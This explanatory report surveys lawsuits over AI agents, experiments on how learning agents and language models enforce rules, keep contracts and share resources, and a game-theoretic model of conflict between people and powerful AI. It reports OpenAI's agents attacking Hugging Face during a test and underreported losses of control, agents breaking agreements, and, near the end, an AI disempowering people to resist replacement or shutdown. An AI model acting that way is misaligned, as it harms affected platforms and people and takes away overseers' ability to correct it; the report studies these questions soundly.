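California is testing how far existing law reaches. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants restitution, $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and court orders to end the alleged practices and make the defendants surrender any profits from them.

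If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, those penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. His first point could also count against OpenAI, since a danger that every laboratory has identified is one that OpenAI could foresee.

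The case also shows how much a regulator may depend on the developer to learn what its agents did. OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of losing control of its agents in tests, according to the complaint, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges the company withheld details of the "full universe of incidents" it knew about. The suit will not settle how to divide responsibility between developers and users, because OpenAI both built and ran these agents.

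Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a defective product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls it an open question whether the state's legal theories will survive, because product liability law developed around physical goods, while a chatbot's output varies with every interaction.

The European Union has addressed part of this problem in its revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective will have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a firm whose supplier's agent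 had cheated it out of a delivery.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework specifically for autonomous AI agents. Someone can still be liable without one, as Air Canada was when it lost its case. The review also found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating authority to agents. This gap is more serious, because even ordinary liability depends on tracing an agent to its principal.

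The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and Singapore has a governance framework for agentic AI. Ruan examined both, along with three other frameworks including the EU's AI Act, and found that some provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal. But an agent on the open internet may deal with people in several countries within a minute, and the agents it creates may create others.

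## Do artificial agents learn to enforce and obey shared rules?

Artificial agents can learn to punish others for breaking a rule, and to follow the rule to avoid punishment. But in the experiments that show this most clearly, the designers rewarded agents for punishing correctly. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model had no such reward, and joined boycotts only to protect their own later trade. Results have been much weaker in experiments where punishing others lowered an artificial agent's own reward.

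The first experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts by acting more or less at random and gradually does more of whatever has earned it reward. Such an agent has no concept of a rule and no respect for law, so it learns to obey only if disobeying has reduced its reward.

### Why a pointless rule can help

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had groups of eight agents search a grid for berries. The berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry earned it only 1 point. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it could hardly tell which berry had poisoned it.

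With a taboo, agents can learn to avoid a poisonous berry without discovering that it is poisonous. The agents could fire a beam at one another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating the berry also made an agent appear a different colour to the others. Hitting an agent marked in this way earned the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents could then learn to avoid the berry because others soon punished them for eating it. Köster and colleagues compare this to a custom among some Latin American groups of adding ash to maize as it cooks. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents a disease that can be fatal, but people who follow the custom generally can't explain it.

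In a third set of populations, the taboo also covered a harmless berry. Agents in these populations avoided the poisonous berry better than agents whose taboo covered only the poisonous berry, while agents with no taboo never learned to avoid it.

The pointless taboo helped because it gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents cannot learn to obey until others have learned to punish, which is difficult for a program that starts from nothing because it has to recognise a marked agent, get close and aim. A second taboo puts more marked agents on the grid early in training. Marked agents look the same whichever taboo they have broken, so what an agent learns from punishing one offence carries over to the other. The order in which the agents learned fits this explanation. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to eat fewer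 forbidden berries. Some populations with only the useful taboo, but none with both, later went back to hitting agents indiscriminately.

Enforcing the extra rule also lowered the group's total reward, by 20 points for each correct punishment and 55 for each mistaken one. Overall, the pointless taboo raised that total only in the middle stages of training.

The designers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and gave agents 15 points for each hit on an offender, almost as many as for four berries. The experiment therefore shows how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not why anyone would enforce a rule when doing so leaves them worse off.

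### Learning a rule from other agents' punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents develop the rule themselves. One of the paper's two games, Allelopathic Harvest, has berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so all the agents gain if they plant a single colour. Half of them prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green, so they disagree about which colour to plant, as players do in a battle of the sexes. Planting also takes time away from eating, which tempts each agent to leave it to the others.

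Every agent could see a public record of when one agent had a chance to punish another and whether it did. Each used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicted which conduct the group would punish. An agent then received an internal bonus for punishing conduct that its classifier predicted would be punished, and an internal penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

This design amplifies chance differences in whom agents punish. If agents happen to punish green planters slightly more often at first, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus leads everyone to punish the same way, and planting green becomes a bad choice. Over 20 runs, the most common colour ended up covering more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more than similar agents without the classifier. The total amount of punishment hardly changed, so the gain must have come from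 how the agents used it.

Some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite. We would expect this from the folk theorem, since punishment can sustain a poor equilibrium as firmly as a good one.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered, using a second game about cleaning up pollution. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than agents with the public record, but better than agents with no classifier. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's gains rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once all the agents stop doing something, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier stops classifying it as wrong. The researchers solved this by freezing the classifiers early on, which would be a serious drawback wherever the rules need to change.

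Although nobody outside the group rewarded these agents for punishing, the bonus gave them a preference for punishing whatever the group punishes. A purely self-interested agent would not have this preference.

### A rule that everyone can see

In both experiments, agents had to infer the rule from rewards or from one another's behaviour, whereas Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires a public institution that announces it. *Altared Environments*, an anonymous submission to a machine-learning conference, adds such an institution to a version of the berry game. This "altar" is a patch in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour. An agent that steps on it stores the colour in a memory slot.

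Sixteen agents took part, eight of which preferred red berries and eight green. A berry of the preferred colour was worth 2 points and any other was worth 1. Planting earned nothing. Each agent took on the colour it had last planted, and could turn grey after eating until it planted again, so the others could spot a free-rider. Any agent could zap another, which cost the target 10 points. What the zap did for the agent that fired it depended on the condition:

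| Condition | Zapping a red agent | Zapping any other agent | Can agents see the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule (plant red) | −10 | +10 | No |
| Visible rule (plant red) | −10 | +10 | Yes, on the altar |

The agents with a visible rule scored highest and were ahead of the hidden-rule group throughout training. This comparison counts only points from berries and losses from being zapped, so rewards for zapping others do not inflate it. Red berries made up more than 95 per cent of the crop in both groups that had a rule, while agents in the free-sanctioning condition never settled on a colour.

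The two groups with a rule differed more in how they maintained it. Agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing once red had become the dominant colour, and several went back to eating without planting or to planting other colours. Under the visible rule, correct punishments kept increasing and fewer agents did either.

The result supports the idea that a public standard helps a group coordinate its punishments, but the design has two weaknesses. A correct zap earned an agent a net 10 points, as much as five of its favourite berries, so the study doesn't show that self-interested agents would punish when doing so lowers their own reward. It also has no condition with an altar but no reward for correct zaps, which would have tested whether a public rule is enough by itself.

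The second weakness is that the altar always displayed red. An agent could learn to punish everyone who wasn't red without consulting the altar, as agents did when the rule was hidden. The altar may have made this easier to learn, as the paper suggests, but showing that agents read it would require changing the rule from time to time. The paper proposes such changes as future work.

### Finding out whose rules count

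A newcomer to a real community may find several bodies that claim to make the rules. Hadfield and Weingast's model assumes that buyers already know which body to consult. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent built on the language model GPT-4 could find out which one to consult.

The researchers placed the agent in a simulated village called Skymeadow and told it to be a good citizen. At the start of every round, one or more chieftains announced which of five fruits everyone should pick. The other villagers followed a fixed script and criticised anyone who picked the wrong fruit. The researchers added a "normative module" to the agent, which predicted before each action whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise a choice. Chieftains whose views didn't match the villagers' lost influence over the agent's decisions.

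In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples and the villagers all ignored her. The agent with the module often obeyed her anyway when it had one villager to learn from, but almost never when it had five. With five, a version without the module kept picking apples despite the criticism. In the other experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers all followed the same one. The agent with the module picked the fruit that chieftain called for at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the version without it often failed to.

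The agent was good at finding out what a community punishes, which is one part of normative competence. Sarkar and colleagues name the lack of payoffs as a key limitation of the study. The villagers were scripted to enforce the rule whatever the consequences for themselves, and criticism mattered to the newcomer only because its instructions made it care about being a good citizen.

### Models that share a lake

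*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. If they overuse the resource, it collapses. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most of the failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overuse. A catch limit could help such agents even if none of them wanted to cheat, because they would not have to work out for themselves how much they could safely take.

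In 2026, researchers began letting the models write the limits. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents proposed laws as short computer programs, voted on them and lived under those that passed. The agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 units of fish, and whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to that maximum. They could take 50 a round indefinitely and needed only 35 to survive. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each.

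Groups with laws completed all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups without laws. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21 after correcting for the study's six comparisons).

Rehm also ran a version in which the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not for five. Only one of the 40 groups with laws had no deaths from hunger. The agents often drafted laws that would have removed a member, but then voted them down. In a replay with a fixed text, models approved a removal 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the same removal would take effect only in a later crisis. When Rehm gave the groups a reserve of 100 units to share out, 11 of 40 avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members.

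These experiments are about lawmaking. Software carried out every law that passed, so no agent had to decide whether enforcing a law was worth the trouble.

### Paying to punish

A public-goods game comes closer to the theory, because its players can spend their own money to punish others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted one that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend each one to give another member a token or to take three away.

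If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so an agent gains 15.4 by keeping all 20. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, so agents that act together can deter this with few tokens. But each punisher spends its own tokens while most of the benefit goes to others, and because the game shuffled the agents' names every round, no agent could build a reputation for being strict.

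| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than older kinds of model, but the reasoning models did not all behave alike. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, while o3-mini at medium reasoning never did. Two of the other reasoning models were run only once each. The models compared also differ in more than how long they reason.

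All the models rewarded more than they punished. A reward moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four, so the models' approach was less wasteful than the people's. But it may be less robust, because an agent that contributes nothing loses little by missing a few rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence.

Later evidence adds to this doubt. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas in the original experiment with people it had raised contributions by about twelve tokens. The models often punished the agents that gave the most, although one with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors instead. How much an agent punished was almost unrelated to how much punishment it had just received, so revenge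 does not explain this. The agents had no shared rule about what counted as an offence, so their behaviour resembles the problem that a classification institution is supposed to solve.

Agents that punish cheats can also be punished for it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents began to punish those who had failed to punish cheats. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly everyone cheated in two of ten groups, and anyone who punished a cheat was punished for disrupting order. In another study the paper reviews, Claude used costly punishment sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

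*In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that such experiments reveal little about the models, because the researchers set the payoffs, which largely determine the result. This goes too far, since Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini faced identical payoffs and one gave more than three times as much as the other. Another objection is that a model may recognise a public-goods game from its training data. This is hard to rule out, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found much the same behaviour in two models when they presented the game as a story.

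### How newer models behave

By 2026, defection was no longer limited to reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In games played only once, every recent model nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most games. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites further work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice.

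Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions. Their results are more useful for showing whether self-interested models respond to the arrangements that game theory recommends. On a scale where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates, models averaged 7 per cent in single games and 59 per cent when the same players met repeatedly. Payoffs were higher still when the models could appoint a mediator or sign binding contracts. Simulated competition, in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones, raised the figure for repeated games to 99 per cent. Selfish agents that understand a repeated game can therefore earn almost as much as they would if everyone cooperated.

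The agents did much worse when they changed partners every round, as merchants at a medieval fair did. Payoffs reached only 32 per cent when each player could see what its partner had done in recent rounds. In theory, also seeing whom the partner had played against should help, because it lets a player tell whether the partner was punishing a cheat or cheating an honest player. But payoffs fell to 23 per cent when players had this information.

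The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model spared traders this work by reducing a partner's history to one fact, whether he had an unpaid judgment. A similar label might help language models, which seem to handle long records poorly. Tewolde and colleagues suggest studying reputation systems that state a social norm explicitly, but they have not tested one.

### Good rules or good agents?

An alternative is to build agents that care about one another. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, proved that in some settings such agents can do better than self-interested ones whatever rules the designer writes. They give each agent the payoff

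*u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total for everyone, and λ measures how much it cares about that total. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 6λ and defecting is worth 5 + 5λ. An agent therefore cooperates when λ is at least 2, which amounts to valuing the other player's payoff two thirds as much as its own. If λ lies between 1/3 and 2, the game becomes hawk-dove.

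A fine could also produce cooperation here, but the theorem is about cases where fines can't. Suppose two firms' agents are writing software together, and a contract can require each to deliver its part but can't specify how carefully it must work. More generally, a rule must treat situations the same way if its designer can't tell them apart, even if the best conduct differs between them. Huang and colleagues assume that under any rules the designer could adopt, there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome for the group is not a Nash equilibrium. On average, self-interested agents must then fall short of the best possible total payoff. Agents that care enough about the total payoff can achieve the best one if they know which situation they are in.

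The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the best outcome is sometimes out of reach for self-interested agents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem fails where rules can cover everything that matters. They think such cases are unrealistic, which is plausible for most commercial dealings. But the size of the loss depends on what the rules leave out, and it could be small.

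They also ran experiments with five models, including GPT-5.4. In one experiment, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chose how much effort to make, and no contract could depend on that effort. The table gives the share of the best possible total payoff that the pairs achieved, averaged over the models.

| | Told to maximise their own payoff | No instruction about motives | Told to maximise the group's total |
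|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Agreement without enforcement** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| **Agreement enforced by software** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

The middle column, which covers models given no instruction about motives, seems more informative than the gap of about 60 points in the bottom row between selfish and prosocial agents, which Huang and colleagues emphasise. That gap is hardly surprising, since both kinds of agent were following an instruction, and the prosocial ones had been told to maximise the total. Without an agreement, the models in the middle column behaved almost as selfishly as those told to be selfish. Once they had discussed and approved an agreement, they mostly kept it, even though nothing enforced it. GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 93 per cent. In theory, the agreement should have made no difference, since each agent could still gain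 by breaking it. These models appear to have some disposition to keep their word, although a single sentence in the prompt telling them to be selfish removed most of it.

In the lake setting, groups of prosocial agents also lasted about four months longer on average than selfish groups, whatever kind of agreement they had. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch, partly because the agents set limits far below what the lake could sustain and seldom revised them. Even when software enforced the limit, selfish agents tried to exceed it in 28 per cent of rounds.

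One selfish agent can ruin a group that relies on prosocial dispositions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with a λ of 2 keeps cooperating with a partner that defects every time, and gets 0 while the partner gets 5. Huang and colleagues report that a single defector could cause the lake to collapse while outearning everyone else.

Institutions are stronger here, because a good one can entirely prevent some kinds of misconduct, whoever the agents are. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement whose central ledger checked every action against the true state of the world. They then damaged the inhabitants' minds, fed them false information and finally replaced them all with a language model. The amount of useful work changed greatly, but the ledger never accepted a false report of a finished job, including among the 2,581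 completion claims from the language-model agents. In one test, agents that believed a lie wasted about 900 actions per run on it, and the ledger rejected every invalid attempt.

No agent in the experiment was looking for a way around the ledger. The ledger also worked because it could detect whether a job was finished. It could not have detected agents that met every formal requirement but did careless work, and there Huang and colleagues' prosocial agents have the advantage. Those agents need some way to keep selfish ones out, and Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before agreeing to cooperate. Where owners keep that code private, someone else would have to inspect it and vouch for the agent, so the group would still depend on an institution.

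## Can contracts and property rights keep AI systems and people cooperating?

Contracts can keep selfish AI agents cooperating with each other, as long as something detects breaches and collects the payments owed. Contracts are much less certain to keep the peace between people and powerful AI systems with different goals, because either side might be able to destroy the courts that enforce them.

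### Paying the partner

Suppose two agents face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and can sign a contract before they play. Under the contract, an agent that defects must pay 3 to the other agent. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 3 in compensation by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. So A does best by cooperating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it, so both gain by signing.

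Any payment above 2 has this effect, as any fine above 2 did, but the money goes to the victim instead of a court. This gives the victim a reason to report a breach, and also to allege one that never happened.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended the idea to games that last many periods and change as the agents act. One agent proposes a contract, which sets payments among the agents for each situation and each combination of actions, and may include a payment for signing. Any other agent can veto it. If nobody does, the agents can still act however they like, but the payments happen automatically.

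Christoffersen and colleagues proved that selfish agents will then behave in whatever way maximises their total reward. The proof requires that every agent can see the full state of the game, that only one agent makes proposals, and that this agent can attach almost any payment to any action. If R is the largest reward possible in one period, payments must be able to reach R/(1 − δ), which is 50 when R is 5 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which no player relies on a threat that it would not carry out.

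The proposer has no reason to offer the others more than they would get without a contract. It keeps the rest, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 without a contract, and the best total is 6, with 3 for each agent when both cooperate. The proposer can therefore charge the other agent 2 for signing a contract to cooperate, which leaves the proposer with 5 and the other with 1.

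Christoffersen and colleagues think that this often doesn't matter, for example when a fleet of robots has to agree on locations, but that it is clearly unfair in other settings. The result can fail if a second agent can also make proposals, because an agent may steer the game towards situations where it would do well without a contract, so that the other has to offer it more. Capping the payments would make the outcome fairer but might lower the total.

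They also claim that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is optimal, which seems too strong. A contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. If each agent expects the others to reject every contract, its vote changes nothing, so universal rejection is also an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for the contracts in their experiments with language models, and note that rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. Contracts therefore leave the agents with a coordination problem, although it should be an easy one when signing makes them all better off.

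### Agents that learn to bargain

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents trained by reinforcement learning. The games included a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game in which each unit invested returned 1.2 units, shared equally among the group. With eight agents, an investor gets back 0.15 of each unit. A contract that charges agents for what they withhold makes investing worthwhile if the charge is above 0.85 per unit.

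The other three games were more like small simulated worlds. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a contract could make agents pay for picking in a sparse patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and a contract could reward agents for each piece they remove. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, and each car loses 1. The cars gain nothing by letting the ambulance past, so they won't do so unless it pays them.

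In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes. Agents that trained separately and agents that could only give each other gifts ended up at the poor equilibrium. A gift does not commit the giver to anything in advance, so it can't change which outcomes are equilibria.

Contracts worked less well at first in the harder games, such as Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent can't judge a contract until it has learned how everyone will behave under it. The researchers therefore had the agents spend the first nine tenths of their training under randomly chosen contracts, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three simulated worlds, these agents did at least as well as a single controller trained to run the whole group, except in Harvest with two agents, where the field was large enough for them to stay out of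 each other's way.

These contracts were far simpler than the ones in the theorem. Each had one adjustable number, such as the price of clearing a piece of waste, and the researchers had already worked out which behaviour the agents should pay for. The experiments show that learning agents can find a good price, but they don't show that agents can work out what to put in a contract.

### Contracts and mediators for language models

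Tewolde and colleagues had language models write the contracts themselves. Each model proposed a contract, the models voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to accept the winning one. On a scale from 0 per cent (universal defection) to 100 per cent (universal cooperation), the models averaged 80 per cent with contracts and 7 per cent in single games without contracts.

They averaged 70 per cent with mediators. A mediator here is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too. If A plays for itself, the mediator defects for B, and A gets at most 1. If B plays for itself, A does at least as well by delegating as by any other choice. This involves no payments, so a mediator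 can help players who can't pay each other.

The mediator's lower average was partly due to GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, which often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. In simulated competition that favoured more successful models, both arrangements reached about 100 per cent.

A group often needed only one player that could write a good contract, because the others could vote for it. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. The models did worse in a game about trust, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a working contract 83 per cent of the time and the other models did so 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

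The models shared the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 per cent without reasoning and 106 per cent with it, so it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent and GPT-4o 45 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A firm whose agent negotiates badly could therefore end up paying for much of the group's cooperation.

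In these experiments, software carried out the contracts exactly as written. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, instead studied agreements in ordinary language that agents had to carry out themselves over many steps in an uncertain environment. The agents agreed on efficient contracts when uncertainty was low, but when it was high, they often agreed to terms that were wasteful, one-sided or impossible to meet, and did worse than simple rules of thumb. They also frequently broke contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to satisfy.

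This is less encouraging than the result from Huang and colleagues, whose models mostly kept an unenforced agreement when nobody had told them to be selfish. Whether a model keeps an agreement seems to depend heavily on the setting, so relying on models to do so would be unwise.

### What the contract can't reach

A contract can attach payments only to things that somebody can check. Suppose the agents in the prisoner's dilemma detect a defection with probability *p*, and the defector then pays *t*. Defecting against a cooperator brings 5 − *pt* on average, so the contract works only if *pt* is above 2. A payment of 3 is enough if *p* is above two thirds. If only one defection in four is detected, the payment has to exceed 8, like the court's fine, and an agent that doesn't have that much can't credibly promise to pay it.

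Raising the payment does not help when nobody can ever observe whether the agents did what they agreed to do, such as write software carefully. It also does not help with events that nobody foresaw, and every contract leaves some of these out.

Someone or something also has to interpret a contract's terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares two ways to do this in a game where players agree to cover particular tiles for each other. In one, a program turns the agreement into code and enforces it. In the other, the agreement stays in ordinary language and a language model acts as judge. The language model can use judgement when a term is vague, which code can't, but it may get the meaning wrong or be open to manipulation.

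Finally, the theory assumes that whoever owes the payment will make it. Agents could deposit the money before they start, so that a program can release it to the victim. This works for agents trading small sums on a platform that neither controls, but it would not work for a player strong enough to take over the platform.

### People and AI systems as rivals

Salib and Goldstein, the legal scholar and philosopher who also proposed the A-corp with Yonathan Arbel, consider that kind of player in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is at least as capable as people at most valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. They assume that its goals differ somewhat from ours and that it is moderately powerful, so people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of defeating them.

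Each side can either attack (try to permanently disempower the other) or leave the other alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

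Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates these payoffs. An AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the police and courts will support the developer if the AI resists. The developer benefits from the replacement, but everybody bears the risk that the AI will retaliate. If either side attacks, it will want to disable the other completely, because a survivor could strike back. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

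Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation could be an assurance game or a game of chicken, but say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The payoffs also depend on how little the AI cares about people. As in Huang and colleagues' version of the dilemma, an AI that valued the other side's payoff two thirds as much as its own would have no reason to attack, so fairly good alignment would solve the problem without changing the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody knows how to align such systems reliably, and that AI systems faithfully serving rival groups of people would still conflict.

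### Why protection from harm might not be enough

The law could forbid people from deleting an AI system or changing its goals, while still letting its owner force it to work. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing the human attack with exploitation.

| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

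The only equilibrium is now for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. Both do better than they would in a war, but if people became kinder and left the AI alone, the AI would do better to attack them.

Protecting the AI is also a fragile solution. It works only if the AI gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting and people keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. They have 5,000 in this table, but Salib and Goldstein calculate that no level of protection would have worked if a successful attack had been worth 3,999 in the original game.

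That calculation assumes exploiting an AI produces no more in total than attacking it does. This is doubtful, because an attack destroys things, while an exploited AI keeps working. If exploitation produced 6,000, protection could easily succeed.

Salib and Goldstein's argument about credibility is stronger. Each protection people give an AI limits how much work they can get out of it, which makes them worse off, so the AI has reason to doubt that the protection will last. People who expect AI to become more powerful also have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War as a war that such fears arguably started.

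### Small trades

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts can enforce small exchanges, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other wouldn't work, because the victim of a breach would have no court left to sue in.

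Without a contract, a single exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would like to receive the goods and give nothing. Each side gets 3 if both honour the deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. With an enforceable contract, the cheat in effect pays 3, of which 2 goes to the victim and 1 is lost to litigation, so each ends up with 2. Both sides therefore do best to honour the deal.

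An attack still brings 5,000, but only once, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack would have brought. People have a selfish reason to keep respecting the AI's rights because each trade leaves both sides better off, whereas protection from harm only divides up what already exists.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
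| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes conflict less likely among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This makes the general idea plausible, but none of these people expected their trading partners to become many times more capable within a few years, as AI systems might.

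### How patient do the two sides have to be?

The figure of 1,667 exchanges ignores discounting. With a discount factor of δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so adding exchanges can never bring the total to 5,000. Salib and Goldstein are therefore wrong to write that discounting would, in general, simply mean that more exchanges were needed.

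If the two sides trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 allows a nearly 20 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end, but only about 3 per cent if they trade once a week. More valuable trades would lower the required δ, so the model does not rule out peace. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to care about trade after that, and the same is true of a government that expects AI to overpower it.

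Another problem with the model is that an attack replaces everything a player has earned so far, instead of adding to it. In a three-round example in the article's appendix, each exchange brings 4 and an attack on a peaceful partner brings 10. A player who has already earned 8 would end up with 12 after one more exchange, but only 10 after attacking. If it could keep the 8, attacking would leave it with 18. War might destroy some of what a player has saved, but it can't undo what the player has already enjoyed. Peace therefore has to depend on the value of future trade, with no known last round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge elsewhere that the number of exchanges must be indefinite.

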